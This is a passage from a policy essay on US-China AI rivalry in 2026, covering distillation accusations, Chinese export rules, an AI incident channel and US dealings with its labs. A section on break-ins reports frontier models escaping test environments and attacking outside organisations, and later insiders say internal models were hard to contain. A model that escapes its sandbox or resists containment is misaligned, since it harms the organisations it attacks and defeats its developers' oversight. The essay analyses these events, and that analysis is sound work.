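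The stakes in this dispute are lower than those Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind, because distillation can narrow the American lead but doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Beijing's conduct is therefore better evidence of how it handles pressure over a commercial advantage than of how it would behave in an emergency.

### The accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms early in 2026. The American government took up the complaint in April, a month before President Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. The figures come from the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware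 industry demonstrates why* (2026). They average roughly 1,150 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might reach that number, so the accusation depends on showing that the accounts were coordinated.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released a model called Kimi K3, and some people speculated that the company had trained it with American companies' intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions in July.

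On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory with far more detail. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarizes what the agencies alleged about each company.

| Company | What the agencies accused it of |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
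| Moonshot AI | Taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting records of models' reasoning and other training data, and trying to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

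According to the agencies, the companies disguised their requests by opening fraudulent accounts, using the same account from many addresses, and going through cloud providers and resellers that remove identifying data. When an American lab blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies advised American labs to improve detection, share intelligence and consider secretly giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, none of which requires Beijing's help.

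### What "awareness" claims

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not allege that the government ordered or encouraged the campaigns. The Next Web noted that this wording was cautious for an advisory so specific about technique.

Under strict responsibility, the phrase would be unnecessary, because China would be answerable for its labs whatever it knew. Under a fault-based rule, the United States would have to show that Beijing was aware of the campaigns, could have stopped them, and ought to have done so. Beijing almost certainly could have stopped them, since it can summon Alibaba to a meeting at any time. Its duty to do so is harder to establish, because distillation itself is legal and much of the alleged misconduct is breach of private companies' terms of use.

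The public evidence that Chinese officials knew of the campaigns is indirect. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the agencies argued that the scale of the campaigns indicates that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Scale alone does not show this, because six competing companies would each have a commercial reason to copy a stronger model even if no official knew. The documents that Reuters reviewed are better evidence because they show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, although they do not instruct companies to distill American models.

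Chinese state institutions have also used the technique. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), an earlier Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The state's part in that work went beyond "awareness". But the military research is separate from the six companies' campaigns and doesn't show that Beijing knew about their fake accounts.

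American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July, before the advisory appeared, so from then on Beijing at least knew of the accusation. The Geneva tribunal held Britain's failure to act on repeated American warnings heavily against it. The United States could make a similar argument about anything Chinese labs did after July, though the argument would be weaker for the campaigns of 2024 and 2025.

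The agencies may have hedged because their intelligence was thin. They may also have wanted to leave room for diplomacy, since Trump was about to receive Xi Jinping in Washington. Biden made a similar choice with Russia after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

American proposals for punishment also tend to focus on the companies. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, recommends raising the pressure in phases, using the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it, together with a new sanctions order and lists of companies linked to the Chinese military. The government could impose these penalties without establishing what Beijing knew. They would harm the Chinese government only to the extent that it values the companies, and its responses suggest it values them a good deal.

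### Beijing's answers in public and in private

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the sanctions threat on July 27. It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and called the American approach "AI hegemony", as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported. It added that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation, and that China would take all necessary measures against actions that substantially harmed its interests.

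Two Chinese ministries responded within a day of the September advisory. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the ministry urging Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears".

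The commerce ministry gave a longer and tougher answer. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique and "a normal technical and commercial issue". The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards, because some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson said China would "surely take resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", but also offered constructive talks on the basis of equality.

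These answers defend the companies and threaten retaliation. Neither ministry argued that the labs were private businesses acting without the government's knowledge, although the advisory's cautious wording allowed for that defense. That argument would have suggested that the labs had done something wrong. Calling the practice normal avoids the question of who knew about it, because a government doesn't have to justify allowing normal business.

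There is some tension between calling an accusation groundless and calling the conduct normal, because the first suggests that the companies didn't do it and the second that it wouldn't matter if they had. Lawyers often make both arguments at once, and here either one supports the conclusion that Beijing has nothing to investigate.

The ministry's description fits much of what Chinese developers do. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's own researchers have openly described using OpenAI's models to write training material. But the campaign Anthropic alleged was several thousand times larger than the Shanghai project and relied on false identities. The commerce ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, did not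 mention false accounts or disguised traffic.

The charge of double standards also leaves out how companies get access to the models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so an American company can distill one without opening a fake account or evading a block. The charge is fairer against American officials who treat distillation itself as theft.

China's threat of countermeasures was credible because in 2025 it had answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the controls cut supplies to the United States and other countries, and that Washington was still trying to restore them the following September.

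In private, Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne on November 17 gives the first account of meetings in Chengdu in July between the US Commerce Department and Chinese regulators. The Americans warned that some collection of model outputs could be intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes only from the American side, and neither government agency responded to Reuters.

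If the account is accurate, the two governments could have made a deal in which Beijing kept distillation legal but punished companies that bought access through fake accounts, and Washington supplied the names and evidence, as it did with Russia's ransomware gangs. But Beijing would still have decided what counted as theft, and it might not have counted breaking an American company's terms of use.

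### What China did to its own labs

While Beijing was defending its AI companies against American accusations, it was also tightening its control over them. On July 8, Reuters reported that officials had met over the past month with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried the story, the commerce ministry led the talks and the state planning agency took part. The talks covered both closed and open models, including some that the companies had not yet released. One source said that officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offense and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

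Nothing was final, and two sources said the limits might apply only to future models. In May, a group of legal experts had suggested one possible design for such limits in a discussion that a Supreme People's Court journal summarized. Under it, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or not be released at all.

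The ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed milder rules on October 16. Their draft revision of China's export control list added 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, relies mainly on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, to explain the draft. The controls would apply to a company that licensed the underlying technology abroad or installed it on foreign servers. Foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website, a phone app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Open-source releases would get automatic licenses. The ministries invited comments until November 15.

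On October 22, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so this did not open a new market. But both companies were on the American list of six, and Beijing cleared their releases about six weeks after the advisory. Beijing would have been unlikely to start with these two companies if it wanted to show Washington that it was disciplining its labs.

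#### Pressure or self-protection?

China's reported controls cover what its AI labs send out, so they don't address the American complaint about what the labs take in. A lab could follow all the reported rules and continue distilling Claude. In contrast, China's 2002 missile export rules covered the sales that Washington had been complaining about.

The timing doesn't support the sanctions threat as an explanation either. The meetings with companies began around June, before Bessent's announcement and well before the advisory. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In early June, China issued strict rules on overseas deals involving its technology and data. It was also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. These actions suggest that the government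 was worried about losing technology, companies and talent.

American capabilities and export controls probably did more to shape the Chinese rules than American complaints about distillation did. Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. The limits Beijing was considering were similar to those the United States had imposed in June, when it barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable.

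The new rules could also help Beijing carry out its threats. According to the commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. If Beijing licenses the export of those models, it could someday withhold them from the same start-ups, much as it withheld rare earths. The draft provides for automatic licenses, so Beijing has not chosen to do this, but it is easier to tighten an existing export control list than to create one during a crisis.

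#### No limit on distillation

None of the reported measures limits distillation. Because online services are exempt, a foreign developer could still distill a Chinese model in the usual way, by sending it questions through its API and training on the answers. Beijing is consistent on this point, since it calls the practice normal when Chinese companies do it and leaves Chinese models exposed to it. It will be stricter about leaks and theft of proprietary technology if the proposal from the summer meetings goes ahead.

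Registration does give Beijing a convenient way to impose limits if it ever wants to. Officials who review models before release could ask where the training data came from and reject models built on fraudulently obtained outputs. Having this procedure makes it harder for the government to argue later that it lacked the means to act, as Russia's arrest of the REvil suspects did for Moscow.

### American curbs and Chinese releases

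Without a commitment from Beijing, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their systems for detecting and blocking distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

On November 19, the US Commerce Department also began requiring Chinese companies to get a license before using large computing clusters in overseas data centers. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips abroad that they could not import.

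The News International describes effects on three of the companies in the advisory:

- Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November. The blocks on distillation had already held up its development, and the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The company released a model a quarter of that size instead.
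- Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia.
- Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their lag behind the best American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

This is early evidence, because the rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared. The rule cannot have caused the earlier delay to GLM-5.5, and a lab that has fallen behind for other reasons could blame American restrictions. DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate for internal use, so it is more informative. It implies that distillation is worth three to six months to a leading Chinese lab.

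That is also roughly what Washington was asking Beijing to give up when it asked for limits on distillation. The benefit is large enough to explain why Beijing refused to condemn distillation, but Chinese labs could survive without it. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. DeepSeek's estimate doesn't settle that disagreement, because it assumes the company starts from the present and keeps everything it has already learned.

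Blocking distillation reduces what the labs gain from it and doesn't depend on Beijing's cooperation, whereas sanctions raise what Beijing expects to lose. If blocking works well, Beijing would also give up less by banning distillation, though Washington would have less need for a ban.

The chip rule gives Beijing little reason to restrain its labs. It applies to companies because they are Chinese, so a company that has never distilled anything needs the same license as one on the list of six. This is close to strict responsibility, and it does not excuse governments that regulate carefully, as the rule in the earlier worked example did to make regulating more attractive. If Washington promised easier licensing for companies whose training data had passed an independent audit, Beijing and its labs would benefit from good behavior.

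The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but Beijing still received Trump warmly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate against action taken on the grounds of distillation. This rule was about chips, so Beijing could choose not to retaliate without contradicting that threat.

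Trump also hoped China would buy more American farm goods, and the two governments were working on a tariff deal and a trade truce. As with Pakistan in 2004, these other interests limited how hard the United States pressed its accusations. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from his three meetings with Xi during the year.

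### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments agreed to talk about AI despite the quarrel. In New York on September 20, twelve days after the advisory, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of these talks. China's commerce ministry later called the AI discussion at that round of trade negotiations the first under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

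Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), another ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' statements. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

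The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". The American name could mislead anyone who knows the term from MAIM. Neither statement includes a promise to disclose progress toward AI that surpasses humans, which a frightened rival would most want to know about.

It is unclear what either government has agreed to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that the two governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what an alert would contain. In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China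 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

That last gap matters because, as Levi noted about stolen nuclear material, a warning also identifies its sender as the source. If Beijing reported that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese lab, it would give Washington grounds for sanctions against the lab. Neither government has announced immunity or a reduced penalty for reporting. The channel makes a warning quicker to send, but a government that expects to escape blame by staying quiet still has a reason not to send one.

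The channel is also badly suited to the earlier dispute over distillation. Distillation takes place over months, through millions of ordinary-looking requests, and Beijing doesn't accept that it is an incident. The dialogue is a better place for the subject, and the commerce ministry mentioned the dialogue when it offered professional discussions in its September statement. On September 28 the foreign ministry repeated that China was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

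Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. The report doesn't describe the guardrails, and in September Trump had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It is therefore too early to treat them as a commitment by either side. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count it as the exchange they had promised for November. There is no clear public confirmation that their officials also held a separate session that month.

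## How the United States has treated its own AI companies

American labs angered foreign governments several times in 2026, but those governments mostly complained to the companies. So there is little direct evidence of how Washington would react if a foreign state held it responsible, as it has tried to hold Beijing responsible over distillation. There is more evidence of what Washington can do. For its own reasons, it has forced one lab to withdraw its best models, tried to punish the same lab for limiting military use, and persuaded six companies to accept audits.

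### Break-ins during tests

Milder versions of the hypothetical accident at the container port came to light in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations, and in August Meta confirmed a similar break-in. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May during testing by an outside security firm, Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the Gemini break-ins to human error in setting up the test and reports that Gemini apparently took no data.

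The best-documented foreign reaction came from the European Union. On July 31, senior European Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against the developers of the most powerful models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office then found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the break-ins insufficient. It sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

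By early December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both labs, possibly that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the models had broken into any organization based in the EU. Officially, it had only asked questions and was still assessing the answers.

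The Commission addressed all of this to the companies. It has not publicly demanded that Washington answer for the break-ins, though officials may have raised them privately. It is less clear what governments outside Europe did. Washington does not appear to have defended the labs over the break-ins or penalized them. The Commission hardly needed Washington's help, because it can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales under the AI Act, and both labs want to keep selling in Europe.

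That power may not extend to what happens inside a lab. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the break-ins, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the labs might still have breached their duty to assess risks. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the law may not cover future incidents.

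The law's limits matter more for the danger that MAIM is meant to prevent. On October 9, the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models escaping control and AI systems that improve themselves. If an American lab began an intelligence recursion on its own machines and sold nothing that came out of it, the Commission might have no legal authority over the project, in which case it would have to ask the US government to act.

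If the Commission ends up fining only OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed their incidents sooner than Google, other labs will have less reason to disclose theirs. The proceedings reported so far concern those two labs, which disclosed in July. Google kept its May incidents quiet for months and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had the story, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*. Google may face questions too, since Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to the most advanced developers around the world.

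### Grok and the threats against Britain

The US government was much less reserved when Britain investigated X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs posted on X. Some of the pictures were of children. By January 6, the images had drawn a backlash from governments around the world, the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

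British ministers said they would support the media regulator, Ofcom, if it decided to block X. On January 11, Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, accused Britain of "contemplating a Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Trump official warns UK on ‘Russia-style’ X ban after Grok row*. In a television interview quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, she said the British government wanted to suppress political views it disliked. The British website JOE cited a newspaper report in which a State Department source said British officials and Ofcom staff could be barred from the United States.

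The threat of a visa ban was believable because the United States had just imposed one. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other people, accusing them of promoting online censorship. Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress, threatened legislation to sanction both Prime Minister Keir Starmer and Britain. She cited Brazil, where she said an earlier dispute over restrictions on X had led to American tariffs, sanctions and canceled visas.

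Britain wanted to use a British law to control what a company did in Britain. Nobody had asked Washington to answer for Grok, but the State Department intervened anyway. Its argument resembled Beijing's reply on distillation. Chinese officials called distillation normal, and Rogers turned a dispute about sexual images into one about free speech, so neither government had to discuss whether its companies had behaved badly. Critics, like Beijing, also accused Washington of a double standard. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* pointed out that the United States had spent years championing a ban on TikTok, a Chinese-owned app with 170 million American users.

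Despite the threats, Ofcom formally opened its investigation on January 12, the day after Rogers's post, with powers to fine X or restrict its service, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). The threats may have made an outright ban less likely, but that is hard to judge because X removed much of the reason for one on January 15, when it announced that Grok would stop producing images of real people undressed wherever such images were illegal.

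California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating whether the images broke state law, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). So the State Department was defending X abroad while California was investigating it for the same conduct. A foreign government that fails to get help from the federal government may find California more willing, at least when American voters also object to the harm. California could do less about a project that the federal government considered vital to national security.

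### Tariffs in answer to fines

Trump has also threatened European governments over fines on American technology companies, although the case that prompted his threats concerned competition law, not AI. On July 23, 2026, the EU fined Google 890 million euros, about $1 billion, for steering users of its search engine and app store toward its own services. The next day, Trump announced a trade investigation. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that he promised "a substantial TARIFF" and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

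The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate with tariffs against countries that treat American commerce unfairly. The White House had used it the day before to announce tariffs on more than 60 countries, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest earlier ones.

A fine under the AI Act could be as large as the one that angered Trump. A lab with $40 billion in yearly sales could owe up to $1.2 billion. If the Commission imposes such a fine on OpenAI, Washington might well treat it as another attack on an American company. It is harder to guess whether Washington would respond the same way to a fine on Anthropic, because parts of the administration have spent most of the year in conflict with that company.

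These episodes suggest that Washington will defend American technology companies even against allies with large trade and security ties to the United States. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to China, because the disputes were over pictures, app stores and money, and neither Britain nor the EU threatened to sabotage anything. An administration that answers a fine with tariffs would presumably respond at least as strongly to an attack on a data center, but it might be more careful with a nuclear-armed rival than with an ally.

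### Taking a model away

The strongest demonstration of Washington's power over a lab is still the June 12 order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows how little justification the government needed. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complied that night. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards, but as far as it could tell, the method only got the model to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

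Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. It also warned that the standard applied to Fable would stop almost every new model in the industry. The government's quick retreat gives some support to Anthropic's claim that the evidence was thin, though a company threatened with a shutdown has an interest in saying so.

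Officials first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and then lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is.

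The order is good evidence that Washington can restrain an AI lab. But officials acted because they feared that hostile users would get around Fable's safeguards, and there is no sign that any foreign government asked for the order. Foreign customers were among those who lost access to the models, and when Washington began to relax the controls, it restored American users' access first. Because Washington acted to keep a lab's model out of foreign hands, the case gives a rival little reason to hope that it would restrain a lab for the rival's sake.

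### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Its four layers of oversight are internal controls, internal audits, outside audits, and supervision by each company's board.

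The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, both to monitor the safety of their models. Deadlines for common standards on internal controls and for board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, noted that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

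Some oversight was probably overdue after the summer's break-ins, which may have helped persuade the White House. There is no evidence that China or anyone else asked for the accord, though its timing could suggest an international bargain, since it came only days after Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

A foreign government judging Washington by a fault-based rule could give it some credit for the accord. Six companies have promised outside audits on a fixed timetable, which is more than they had promised in the spring. But each company hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to anger a client that can hire someone else next year. Foreign governments would also need to see at least some of the findings, because an audit shared only with the White House might make a lab safer without giving anyone in Beijing a reason to believe it is safer.

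The choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair the task force could also feed suspicion abroad. The choice is sensible in that the intelligence agencies know most about who is trying to steal or misuse the models. But Chinese analysts who already regard American labs as an extension of the state could easily see his appointment as confirmation.

The accord would be much more convincing if it became law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this, but the administration would face resistance from its own side. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block risky training. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to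 suit themselves. Sacks's worry is reasonable, because a large lab can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can. But it is a better argument against badly written rules than against rules that apply only to the few companies able to build frontier models.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US government came closest to imposing state control on an AI lab in a dispute that began in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the department's most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

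Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, arguing that the government was illegally retaliating against it, and the courts ruled differently in the two cases.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | A federal judge in San Francisco blocks the administration's wider ban on using Claude |
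| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause the Pentagon's label while it considers the case |
| May 19 | Two of the three appeals judges appear skeptical of Anthropic's arguments |
| Late August | A judge rules for Anthropic and blocks the Pentagon's blacklist |
| Early September | The Pentagon still classes the company as a supply-chain risk |

The label could outlast the August ruling because the Pentagon had issued it twice, under different laws. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) notes that Anthropic was still fighting the second label in the Washington appeals court, and that the government would probably appeal the August decision. MeriTalk explained after the April ruling that Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

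This fell far short of nationalization, because the government never took over the company or decided what it built. It mainly put pressure on the company by ceasing to be a customer, and even that ran into trouble in court. The case suggests that the lawsuits that hindered American takeovers in Intelligence Rising were realistic. However, the judges may be less sympathetic to a lab in an emergency. At the May hearing, two of them questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment on security at all, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

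The purpose of the pressure matters more here than its legal form. A foreign state that presses Washington to control a lab hopes the government will add restraints. In this case, the government punished the lab for refusing to remove limits it had imposed on itself. That fits what AI strategists expect, which is that a state that took control of the labs would push them harder. It also gives rivals some reason to prefer that the labs stay private.

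One dispute between one administration and one company is too little evidence to establish how a future government would behave. The American government did not treat even this company consistently. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a danger to its supply chain, the Commerce Department was allowing other federal agencies to use Mythos.

### A public stake

Public ownership has advocates in American politics, but they are far from power. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public hold a 50 percent stake in AI companies. The usual argument for public ownership is about fairness at home: if a few companies replace much of the country's labor, the public should share the profits and have a say in how the technology develops. At the other end of the debate, the policy analyst Adam Thierer has long argued for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should generally be free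 to try new technologies without first asking the government.

Owning half the shares would not necessarily give the government control, since it could leave all decisions about models to the managers. It could also dictate what a lab may release without owning any shares, as it briefly did in June. Partial ownership has a recent Republican precedent, since the Trump administration took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. But taking half of some of the most valuable companies in the world would be a much bigger step than buying into a struggling manufacturer, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November adds a large group of shareholders who would have to be paid or overruled.

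If Washington owned a stake in a lab, this might mainly affect a state pressuring it by making Washington harder to persuade. In the earlier worked example, a promise to excuse careful governments made regulation better than concealment at a penalty of 200. If the government owned half the lab and a crossing was worth 60 to it instead of 40, regulation would yield 0.1 × 60 − 6 = 0, while concealment would yield 0.5 × (60 − 0.2 × 200) − 5 = +5. The government would go back to hiding the lab unless the penalty exceeded 250.

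This assumes that the government would use its stake like any other investor. Sanders and his supporters would presumably want public owners to slow the labs down or make them safer, and a government elected to do that would value a crossing less. But the stake would also give that government a financial reason to favor a crossing, because the treasury would lose money whenever the lab held back.

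### Models that stay inside the labs

The US government is not known to have hidden an AI project from foreign governments. But it may be getting harder for observers abroad to know what American labs are building, because the labs do not release everything they build.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos to a few partners in April, outsiders at least knew the model existed and roughly what it could do. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

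The report relied on insiders, who disagreed about how serious the problem was. Some thought the companies could fix it, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

Withholding a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution meant to protect the public, but for a foreign intelligence agency it has much the same effect as concealment. If a lab keeps its best models internal, its released models become a poorer guide to its abilities every month, and the agency has to rely more on spying.

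An intelligence recursion would also look like internal use from outside. A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers may be holding it back for safety, using it to build the next one, or both, but a rival would see only that the lab hadn't released it. In the slower version of the earlier example about attacking on suspicion, waiting was better at a suspicion of 20%, but attacking is better above about 34%. A run of missing releases could raise the rival's suspicion that far even if the lab's work hadn't changed.

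The US government may know more than its rivals about American companies' AI models, but possibly not enough. In June, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test models before release, but that promise might not cover a model the company never intends to release. The other controls mostly apply to what a lab sells, so a lab could avoid them without breaking any rule by using its best model only for its own research.

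The accord's auditors could close part of that gap if the companies let them examine unreleased models. Their task is to monitor the safety of the companies' models, and the government could insist on reading that task to include unreleased ones. It could also publish a short account of what the auditors found without revealing how the models work. The government has the power to ask, since it got the six companies to accept audit dates in a single meeting, but it may not want foreign governments to know how far ahead American labs are.
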